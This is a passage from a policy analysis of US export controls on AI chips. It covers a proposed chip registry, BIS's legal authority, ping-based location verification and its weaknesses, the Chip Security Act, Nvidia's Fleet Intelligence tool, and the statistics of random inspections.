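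A more serious doubt is whether BIS could use the data. Current and former officials interviewed for CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* were asked about built-in devices that would monitor exported machinery. Most thought the licensing agencies had neither the time nor the technical skill to analyse the results. "How do I know what all these 1s and 0s mean?" one former official asked. The problem would be milder with a registry, which would produce a few reports per server rather than a constant stream of data. But as of July 2026, BIS's technology was still outdated and its budget relatively small, according to Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, which Avellar thinks would not fully close the gap.

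Chips that have already been sold are harder to include. The 2025 draft applies only to transfers after it takes effect, so an owner who bought servers in 2024 and kept them, or secretly sold them to China before that date, would never have to report. BIS could ask foreign owners for a one-off declaration and compare the answers with manufacturers' sales records. Honest owners would probably answer truthfully, which would leave BIS with fewer chips to worry about, but chips that smugglers have already diverted would remain unregistered.

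*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that unregistered hardware is becoming more useful, because new training methods can combine chips of different types. A developer could supplement its registered chips with old, unregistered ones. This gap in the registry will narrow as new chips make up a growing share of the world's computing power, as long as BIS registers them from the start.

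### BIS's authority over foreign owners

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its legal power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule on another subject, BIS says the act authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, and to take other steps necessary to carry out the act. This supports CNAS's view that the notification requirement needs no new legislation, at least for sales and shipments, because each report concerns a transaction that BIS already regulates.

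A full registry would also need reports when nothing is exported, re-exported or transferred, such as when a Thai company scraps a server or leaves it running for another year. BIS could try to rely on its broader power to require these reports, but it would be safer to make them a condition of the licence under which the chip was sold. Section 743.2 of the EAR, which requires reports after certain high-performance computers are shipped, is a precedent. Since November 2026, BIS has been able to attach this condition to most sales in the five listed countries. In Poland or India, where ordinary buyers need no licence, it would have to use a separate rule or ask Congress for clearer authority.

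Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, BIS also cannot penalize anyone for failing to supply information until the White House budget office has approved the collection and given it a control number. This approval process is routine.

The duty to report is harder to enforce abroad than to create. If a foreign company fails to report, BIS can add it to the Entity List and tell Nvidia's distributors to stop supplying it. That threat will matter to a cloud company that expects to buy chips every year, but not to a front company set up for one order. BIS could still pursue the front company for failing to file, without having to prove where the chips went.

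### Confidentiality and the objections

A complete registry would be valuable to people besides BIS. A competitor could use it to work out how much computing power a company has and when it is expanding. A thief would learn which buildings contain servers worth several hundred thousand dollars each, and a hostile state would have a list of targets. The 2025 draft has reports go to BIS by email, with spreadsheets attached, and contains no rule about who else may see them. That may be adequate for a trial, but it would be a poor way to handle such information for long. Besides hacking, companies have reason to fear that commercial information they give to the government could become public, because a House committee released records of chip approvals for China in 2026.

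The companies interviewed for CSIS's study raised similar concerns about monitoring devices. They worried about leaks of proprietary data, and several experts thought manufacturers would resist a device if Washington could read what it collected. Interviewees in government and industry generally preferred that the manufacturer receive the data and report only anomalies. For a chip registry, this would mean that Nvidia kept the list and BIS asked about particular serial numbers. The government would hold less data, but enforcement would depend on a company that earns money from the sales and was slow to admit that diversion was happening. A better compromise would be for manufacturers to hold the detailed records and for BIS to hold basic records of each chip's serial number, owner and site.

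*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting a registry to certain chips or to large quantities, where personal privacy matters less. This would address the concerns of students and small laboratories, but not those of large cloud companies, whose holdings are what BIS wants to know about.

Foreign governments could object that a Malaysian company should not have to tell Washington about a sale to its neighbour. CSIS's interviewees warned that customers might refuse to share data with the United States, or that their own governments might forbid it. Legally, the EAR already require a licence for some of these sales, and reporting a sale is less demanding than obtaining a licence. The political objection would remain, but BIS could partly address it by sharing the data with foreign governments. Malaysia, for example, could enforce its own export permits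 more easily if it knew which companies held the chips. Governments could also keep national registries and exchange entries for cross-border sales, though BIS would then depend on each government's diligence.

Another worry, as with the Diffusion Rule's caps, is that customers will switch to other suppliers. In CSIS's interviews, companies said that data-sharing would hurt sales most where foreign equivalents exist. Few buyers would accept a slower Chinese chip to avoid basic reporting, but the risk will grow if BIS demands much more than each chip's identity, owner and location.

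### What exists today

In early December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no chip registry, though it receives some of the information one would contain from separate sources. The November 2026 rule requires licence applications for most sales to the five listed countries and reports of sales there to American companies. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) expanded reporting near the start of the supply chain. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes the resulting quarterly reports, which concern chip designers that BIS treats as "authorized". These duties could help BIS learn who orders chips from the factories and who first receives them in certain countries, but they do not give it a history of each chip.

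No law requires BIS to build a registry either. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, comes closest, though it is mainly about verifying location. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. As introduced, the bill would allow the Commerce Department to record each exported chip's location and current end user, and to demand the information it needs from licence holders. That would settle much of the doubt about BIS's authority, but the department could still choose not to keep the record.

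## Checking a chip's location from a distance

A registry entry that lists a chip in Johor records only the owner's claim about where it is. To check that claim without a visit, a regulator needs evidence that the owner can't easily fake. The most promising evidence is how long the chip takes to respond to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is close to the computer that sent the message.

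Engineers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification. In September 2026 CSET judged it the most robust and feasible approach when backed by physical inspections, but warned of serious shortcomings that had received too little attention. The Chip Security Act, which was close to a final vote in Congress in early December 2026, would allow it as one of several ways to check on exported chips.

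### How the check works

The verifier first sets up "landmark" servers at known places. Suppose one is in Singapore and a company has registered 800 H200s at a data centre in Johor. The check of each chip has three steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.

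The signature identifies the chip, as in a registry's identity check, and the clock limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal covers the distance twice. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds gives

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A circle of that radius around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia, but the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away. Even if the owner used a radio link at the full speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres, still short of Hainan.

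The result is a maximum distance, usually well above the actual one, because cables don't run straight and the reply passes through the server's operating system, its network card and several routers. A chip in Johor, 30 kilometres from the landmark, might take 3 milliseconds to respond and so could be anywhere within 300 kilometres. A verifier can narrow this down with more landmarks, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, because the chip must be where the circles around all the landmarks overlap.

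### Why smugglers can add delay but not remove it

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply, but this only enlarges the area where the chip could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a very slow reply could expand that area to the whole globe, which regulators could treat as a warning sign.

Requiring a reply within 10 milliseconds to a message from a landmark in Singapore would stop an owner from passing off a chip in Shenzhen as one in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip takes 26 milliseconds even through perfectly straight fibre. Without the time limit, the owner could defeat a simple identity check by forwarding the landmark's message to China and sending back the chip's answer.

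The verifier may be tempted to allow more time, since some honest operators have poor connections. A limit of 30 milliseconds would let the Shenzhen chip pass if its owner had a good private line, and Avellar lists unused fibre and fast interconnects among the ways to cheat. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues at Texas A&M University express the problem as a formula in *5G CATS* (2026):

hidden distance = signal speed × (longest accepted time − fastest honest time) ÷ 2

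Each extra millisecond of delay in a chip's reply means the chip could be about 100 kilometres farther away. This uncertainty matters little in Johor but a great deal near China. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the chip replied within 1.4 milliseconds, which is too fast for many ordinary connections. In Bangkok, some 800 kilometres from China, the limit would be about 8 milliseconds. The method therefore works better for most data centres in the five countries that BIS listed in November 2026 than for those in northern Vietnam.

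Timing the reply also measures the distance to the key, which may not be where the chip is. A device in Johor with a copied key would answer promptly while the real chip worked in China. James Petrie, a specialist quoted by AI Frontiers, says Nvidia's documents place the key on the die, where removing it would take highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, still consider extraction possible for someone with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying each chip by its measurable hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

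Software is another weak point. An attacker might reinstall an old version of the chip's firmware, the built-in software that would handle the replies, to exploit a flaw the manufacturer has since fixed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's protection against this is probably too weak, so a secure scheme might need new chips.

### Satellites, network addresses and other methods

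Satellite positioning, which phones use, would be an unreliable alternative because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of many data centres and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. The chip would also have to work out its own position and report it, so the verifier would be relying on equipment that the owner controls.

A chip's internet address is easier to collect than delay measurements. It usually indicates the chip's country, and the pattern of networks around it gives further clues. But an owner in Shenzhen can make a chip appear to be in Malaysia by routing its traffic through a rented server in Kuala Lumpur. A verifier that also measures delay would detect the detour.

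CSET compared methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. That result depends on the simulation's assumptions, since no country has yet run either system on a large scale.

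Video inspections and mail-in inspections failed CSET's security test. In a video inspection, staff carry a camera through the data centre while an auditor tells them which rack to open. Avellar warns that software can now generate a convincing fake feed in real time. To counter this, Avellar suggests giving unpredictable instructions and using cameras that digitally sign their footage.

Avellar is more hopeful than CSET about random return requests, in which BIS picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. The method works for chips in storage, which can't respond to a ping, and operators already know how to swap chips. In one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. But a smuggler who could get a single chip through customs might meet the deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen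 to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. The owner could also send a different chip with a copied serial number, unless embassy staff switched it on and tested its key.

### Accuracy and trials so far

CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China, but too coarse to distinguish two data centres in the same city, or even Johor Bahru from central Singapore.

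Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the method on Nvidia's H100, using landmark servers rented from Google's cloud service (described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). This showed that the location of a chip already on the market can be checked without new hardware, but the researchers did not test the method against someone trying to cheat.

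Rajaraman and colleagues tested, only in simulation, whether a cheat could relay replies over fibre without being detected. In their design, the chip's package contains a 5G radio, and a licensed telephone company runs a private mobile cell at the data centre. This avoids the owner's computer and most of the unpredictable delay. The verifier rejected every reply relayed over 300 kilometres or more of fibre. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every reply only when the relay distance was at least 2,000 kilometres, because devices on a normal network wait up to 10 milliseconds for a turn to transmit, which can hide the relay's extra delay. The simulation had one chip on an otherwise idle cell, so results could be worse in a hall with thousands of chips.

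The simulations also show how a verifier can handle false alarms. Rajaraman and colleagues set the time limit so that one honest reply in 1,000 would be too late. A regulator that checked 100,000 chips daily would then get about 100 false alarms a day. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore flag a chip only when it misses at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If an honest chip's misses were independent, it would miss that many in about one in a million runs of 1,000 checks.

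### Chips that do not answer

A ping works only if the chip has power and a network connection. Chips on a ship or in a warehouse can't reply, and a buyer in China can keep a smuggled chip off any network that reaches the landmark servers. The check can prove that a chip is where it should be, but a missing reply doesn't prove that the chip has been moved.

A chip's failure to respond to a location check is still a useful lead if someone has to explain it. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips would have failed to respond whether they were in boxes or in China. But if each chip had to respond within, say, 90 days of delivery, most innocent explanations would no longer hold after the deadline, and BIS would know which serial numbers to ask about.

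Officials have used older methods to track goods in transit. US authorities hid tracking devices in some chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters article quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker works while the servers are in transit, when a ping doesn't, but officials have to know in advance which shipment to follow.

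A chip could also be built to stop working without regular approval. In the 5G design, each successful check lets the chip run for a short time, after which it stops computing unless it passes another check. Smugglers could then no longer ignore the check, but Nvidia's customers, and anyone who depends on their data centres, would have to accept that an outside party could shut those data centres down.

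### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that monitors chips across data centres and reports their location. The company announced it in December 2025 but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). The software uses server data and communication delay to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers could choose whether to install it.

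On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The next day, Congress began three days of hearings on Nvidia's chips reaching China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its records feed into BIS audits. The tool is free, and it remains optional for everyone except these neoclouds. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

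The requirement addresses a real problem, since it would have applied to a company like Megaspeed. It would have missed Janford Realtor and Hao Global, which were American and not cloud companies. Rajaraman and colleagues add that the operator controls the reporting software and can disable or remove it. As with registry reports, a front company set up for one order would lose little by doing so.

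Nvidia would also be checking its own customers. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise, each new owner could leave the reporting to the previous one.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. That July, the White House also told the government to explore the idea in its AI Action Plan.

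The bill has become more flexible since then. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify whether someone has diverted the chip.

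Ping-based verification is one of four ways to comply listed in a July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee. The others are periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that it still controls its chips, and other mechanisms that the department approves. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the March text keeps similar options and lets the department choose. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them.

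The department could therefore satisfy the law with annual audits and paper certificates. That flexibility helps operators whose data centres have no outside network connection, and it lets BIS try several methods before choosing one, as CSET recommends. But it also allows a department that wants to do little to choose the weakest option.

### The bill's passage through Congress

The committee approved the bill unanimously in March. The vote came a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro indictment, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Supporters then sought to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

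Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes this as the final approval the sponsors needed. One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December, and it included all three measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

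The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 9 December. The defence bill still had to pass the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), and then needed the president's signature. Congress was expected to pass it within days. If the March deadline survived the negotiations, the department would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

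The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. If the defence bill failed or lost its chip provisions, the sponsors would have to reintroduce the Chip Security Act in the new Congress, where the earlier unanimous committee vote would have no legal effect. BIS could still make location checks a condition of individual licences, including those it now issues for the five listed countries.

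### The dispute over tracking

Nvidia's main public objection concerns security. After Chinese authorities questioned the company about its chips in 2025, it said they contained no backdoors or kill switches and argued that such features were a bad idea. Critics have compared location verification to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for a built-in way to read encrypted messages.

The comparison is weak for a simple ping, which reveals a rough location and nothing about the data on the chip. The bill also cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to a passage quoted in *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. Still, firmware that answers messages from outside gives hackers one more thing to attack, and a promise in an American law may not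 reassure a foreign buyer who expects that law to change.

Customer distrust is harder to address because it doesn't depend on whether the fears are justified. CSIS asks whether built-in controls would erode global trust in American technology, and China has reason to encourage those doubts. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill, calling the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

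Supporters reply that checks could make it easier to sell chips abroad. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that they could reduce the need for bans or licence requirements covering whole countries. This argument has become stronger since November 2026, because a Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence anyway and might gladly accept a daily ping in return for quick approval. A German company needs no licence at home, so the check would add a burden without getting it faster approval.

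The industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's technical staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account. The H100 demonstration and Fleet Intelligence make it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though "untested" is still a fair description of any system that has to withstand determined smugglers.

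Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure corresponds to 500 servers at $25,000 each, or $1.25 per chip a year if spread over 10 million chips. These estimates exclude the cost of staff to investigate missing chips, and CSET calls the overall cost feasible but "non-trivial".

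Location checks, like a registry, have a gap in covering chips already sold. Manufacturers could offer a firmware update for models that have a suitable key. But the March text covers only chip exports, re-exports and transfers, and a buyer in China with smuggled H100s would have no reason to install the update.

### Owners and users

Even a perfect location check can't identify a chip's owner. If a Malaysian company secretly sells 100 servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same building, the chips still respond from the same place with the same keys.

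The check also cannot show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a processor in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Nvidia chips that Speedmatrix reportedly ran for Alibaba in Johor would have passed every location check. Identifying the customer requires examining contracts, payments and the cloud company's records, so Avellar treats checks on users and uses as separate from checks on location.

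## How many random inspections are enough

Inspectors can check some things in person that a ping can't confirm, such as whether 100 unopened boxes in a Johor warehouse contain servers. No agency could open every box, so inspectors must sample. To have a 95% chance of discovering that 1% of a site's chips are missing, an inspector needs to check about 300 chips, whether the site holds 10,000 or 100,000. Deciding how many sites to visit is harder. If inspectors make an average of three random visits per site every six months, each site has a 95% chance of at least one visit in that period, so the workload depends mainly on the number of sites.

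### Why inspectors should choose by chance

Suppose 1,000 companies hold controlled chips and BIS can visit 100 of them a year. If it works through an alphabetical list, the 900 companies further down know they won't be visited that year. If it picks the 100 at random, every company faces a 10% chance of a visit.

Whether 10% is enough to deter an owner depends on what the owner has to lose. If diversion would earn a cloud company $5 million, and getting caught would wipe out that profit and cost it $50 million in future business, diversion loses money on average when the chance of getting caught exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 50), or about 9%. The same threat may not deter a front company, which has little to lose, but inspections can still expose it.

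Random selection also allows BIS to measure diversion, which its present checks do not. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Of 676 checks, officials rated 38 unfavourable and could not complete another 94. But BIS staff chose these transactions because they looked risky, so the 6% unfavourable rate is a poor guide to exports in general. Staff also chose them in different ways. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, another went back as far as five years, and none carried out a risk assessment.

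By contrast, if 50 chips were missing from a random sample of 1,000, BIS could infer that roughly 3.6% to 6.4% of all listed chips were missing. Some of the missing chips would have innocent explanations, but the result would still help test estimates such as Epoch AI's.

Random inspections need a list of chips to sample from, which is a strong reason to build a chip registry. IAPS argued in 2023 that the registry also needs inspections, because without them owners would have no reason to report sales except a wish to obey American law. It suggested that BIS could start with the registry and add inspections if it suspected smuggling on a moderate or large scale. The prosecutions since then give BIS ample reason to suspect smuggling on that scale.

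BIS's existing records are a poor substitute for a registry. Avellar points out that licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now, and that the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Inspectors can still detect a large shortage from rough numbers. An inspector who expects tens of thousands of chips and finds a building too small to house them has good reason to investigate, even without serial numbers.

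### How many chips to check at one site

Suppose a share f of the chips listed at a site is missing. The inspector picks a serial number at random and asks to see that chip. The chance that it is there is 1 − f, and the chance that n such picks all turn out to be there is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one chip missing is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

Finding one missing chip is enough to justify a full count. If 10% of the chips are missing, checking 29 at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.9^29, or about 95%, of finding at least one. If 1% are missing, the inspector needs 299 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the missing share.

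The size of the site does not appear in the formula. If 1% of the chips are missing, each pick has a 1% chance of hitting a gap, however many chips there are. But the formula assumes that the inspector might pick the same chip twice. A real inspector would set aside each chip already seen, so the missing ones would make up a slightly larger share of those left. This matters when the sample is a large part of the site, say more than a tenth. The exact, or hypergeometric, formula for a site with N listed chips, of which M are missing, is

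1 − C(N − M, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n chips from N. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of finding a gap.

| Chips listed at the site | 10% missing | 1% missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 95 |
| 800 | 28 | 249 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 298 |

The simple formula slightly overstates the number of chips to inspect at a large site, so using it there by mistake does no harm. For a site with only 100 chips, though, it gives an impossible sample size of 299.

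Smugglers usually move whole servers, so once an inspector has seen one chip in a server, the other seven add almost no information. If 1% of the servers are gone, examining all eight chips in each of 38 servers covers 304 chips but gives only a 32% chance of finding a gap. The inspector should instead check one chip in each of 299 different servers. This works even if all the missing servers came from the same hall, provided that the inspector draws the sample from the whole site.

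Random sampling is very good at detecting large thefts but poor at detecting small ones. If a registry had listed all 136,000 of Megaspeed's reported imports at its sites, seven random checks would have had a 96% chance of hitting at least one of the 50,000 or so that Nvidia could not find. But if one server is missing from a site that should have 1,250, an inspector would have to check 1,188 of them for a 95% chance of noticing, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

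### How many sites to visit

Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors go more often to sites with more chips. That is 840 inspections a year for every million chips, more than half of the roughly 1,500 end-use checks that BIS makes annually for all kinds of goods.

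The formula for a single site also explains this estimate. Seventy inspections a month is 420 in six months. If each visit covers a share q of all chips, the chance that at least one visit reaches the site where a particular chip should be is 1 − (1 − q)^420. For this to equal 95%,

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/420) = 0.71%

or about 7,100 chips out of a million. If all sites were the same size, there would be about 141 of them, and each would receive an average of three visits in six months.

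The summary of Grunewald's proposal does not state how large the sites are, but it does describe the visits. Inspectors would check that the number of servers matched expectations and then pick a few at random for closer examination. The count is essential to the 95% figure. A site with 7,100 chips has about 890 servers, few enough to count. If the inspector instead checked only 30 servers at random, a visit would discover a 1% shortage just 26% of the time. The chance of catching that owner within six months would be

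1 − (1 − 0.0071 × 0.26)^420 = 54%

A site with 7,100 H100s needs about 10 megawatts, which is modest for a new AI data centre but far more than a front company's warehouse would have. If each of the 117 approved Malaysian projects that Malaysiakini reported became one site, visiting each one three times in six months would require nearly 60 visits a month in Malaysia alone.

The estimate is much less favourable when chips are scattered. The next table spreads a million chips over sites of equal size.

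| Chips per site | Number of sites | Chance of detection with 70 visits a month | Visits a month for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50 | Over 99.9% | 25 |
| 7,100 | 141 | 95% | 70 |
| 800 | 1,250 | 29% | 624 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4% | About 5,000 |

In each row, the number of visits needed per month is about half the number of sites. If the world's stock of chips grows tenfold but operators put the new chips in existing data centres, inspectors won't need to make more visits, although each visit will take longer. A figure per million chips could therefore overstate the future workload. But it could also badly understate the work of finding smugglers, who can rent many small rooms.

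Allowing repeat visits to a site within the same six months requires more visits, but it prevents owners from knowing that they are safe after an inspection. Without repeats, BIS would need only 141 visits, or 24 a month, to reach every site of 7,100 chips once. But an owner who had just been inspected would know that no inspector would return before the next round, and could ship the chips to China the next morning.

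### The numbers in the 2023 proposals

CNAS proposed in 2023 that BIS sample individual chips instead of sites. The calculation uses the same formula, rearranged to give the number of checks:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, N is the number of smuggled chips and S is the total stock. For a 90% chance of detection with 10,000 smuggled chips in a stock of 1 million, BIS would need to check 229 chips. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounds to 500, or one chip in 2,000. If the stock grew to 10 million and BIS still wanted to detect 10,000 smuggled chips, it would need about 4,600 checks a year, rounded to 5,000. BIS would draw serial numbers every two weeks. With a stock of 1 million, it would select about 18 chips each time, and owners could mail them to an American office instead of receiving a visit. Small, scattered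 sites would be less of a problem because nobody would have to travel to them.

CNAS's figure is lower than Grunewald's 840 visits because its inspections are meant only to show whether chips have been diverted on a large scale anywhere. A smuggler who took 100 chips would have only about a 2% chance of having one of them drawn for inspection in six months. If 10,000 chips were missing, BIS would expect to draw two or three of them. In 2023, when large-scale smuggling was still mostly a forecast, such evidence would have been a valuable warning. By late 2026 prosecutors had already shown that large-scale smuggling happens, so BIS has more need of a programme that identifies the companies responsible.

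CNAS also describes a clean sample as giving 90% confidence that large-scale smuggling has not happened, which is too strong. The 90% is the chance of finding a missing chip if 10,000 are missing. How reassuring a clean sample should be depends on what officials believed beforehand. If they thought large-scale smuggling was 80% likely, a clean sample would reduce that to

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) = 29%

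Nearly one chance in three is a lot of remaining doubt, and current evidence would justify starting well above 80%.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, arrives at a far larger number because his inspectors would be trying to catch forbidden training runs, not smugglers. Chips would occasionally save a trace of the model they were training, and inspectors would look for those traces. The missing share f in the formula is replaced by

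(chips used for the run ÷ all chips) × chance that a chip saved a trace

Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A training run of about 10^25 operations, completed in 30 days, would need only about 1,300 of them. For a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so the job would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

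This is about 500 times as many checks as CNAS proposed, because the target is about 1/80 as large a share of the stock and the deadline is one-sixth as long. With 10 million H100s, Shavit's method needs 77,200 checks a year to catch a training run of 10^25 operations, but only 58 to catch one about 1,300 times as large.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies on the same effect when it argues that inspectors don't need to audit every chip or seller, because a data centre for frontier training requires so many chips. This holds for a developer that keeps its chips in one place, but a buyer in China can build a large cluster from small thefts at hundreds of sites. Shavit foresaw a similar problem with owners who each lend a few chips to a forbidden training run. He proposed sampling from everyone's chips as a single pool, as the CNAS calculation does.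 Inspectors can use a pooled sample to detect that many small thefts add up to a large one, but they will miss most of the individual thieves.

### Which sites to choose

BIS could give every site the same chance of a visit, weight the chances by size, or weight them by risk. To compare these rules, suppose that 20 large data centres hold 40,000 chips each and 1,000 small sites hold 200 each, a million chips in total. BIS regards 200 of the small sites as high-risk, perhaps because their owners registered the companies recently and have no other business. Inspectors make 420 visits in six months. Under the risk-weighted rule, they make 60 visits to large sites, 300 to high-risk small sites and 60 to other small sites, choosing at random within each group. The table gives the chance that a site receives at least one visit. Its last column gives the chance that inspectors visit the site holding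 a randomly chosen chip.

| Rule | Large site | High-risk small site | Other small site | Random chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Size-weighted | Almost 100% | 8% | 8% | 82% |
| Risk-weighted | 95% | 78% | 7% | 81% |

Risk-weighting is more useful than size-weighting because smuggled chips are not a random selection of all chips, although the two look equally good on Grunewald's measure, in the last column. Under size-weighting, each large data centre receives about 17 visits in six months, far more than it needs, while most front companies receive none. Moving most of those visits to suspicious small sites barely weakens oversight of the large ones and makes a visit to a high-risk company nearly ten times as likely. Large sites still need regular visits, because the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases, which account for most of the known diversion, involved tens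 of thousands of chips.

Risk-weighting works only if BIS can recognise risk. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that most of the specialists it interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's guidelines for choosing high-risk transactions, and that they kept no supporting records of their analysis. A random draw with fixed weights would be easier to audit, because a reviewer could check that officials had followed it and had not spared a favoured company.

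A smuggler who knows the rule for selecting sites can exploit it. Under uniform selection, the best plan is to keep all the chips together. If 2,000 chips are at one site, the chance of a visit is 34%, but if they are spread over ten sites, the chance that inspectors visit at least one is 98%. Under size-weighting, the chance is 57% either way. The smuggler would then prefer ten small sites under separate company names, because a visit to one would expose only 200 chips.

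Smugglers gain the most from inside knowledge when inspections are weighted by risk. If BIS considers new companies suspicious, a smuggler who knows this can buy an old one and cut the chance of a visit from 78% to 7%. BIS should therefore keep the exact weights secret, change them from time to time and guarantee every site a minimum chance of selection. CNAS suggested fewer inspections for trusted firms, which is sensible as long as those firms still face some. It also suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips while such purchases remain a small part of the market. This exemption would be awkward to exploit on a large scale, because a smuggler would need 1,250 separate buyers to collect 10,000 chips.

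### Incomplete lists, advance notice and fake chips

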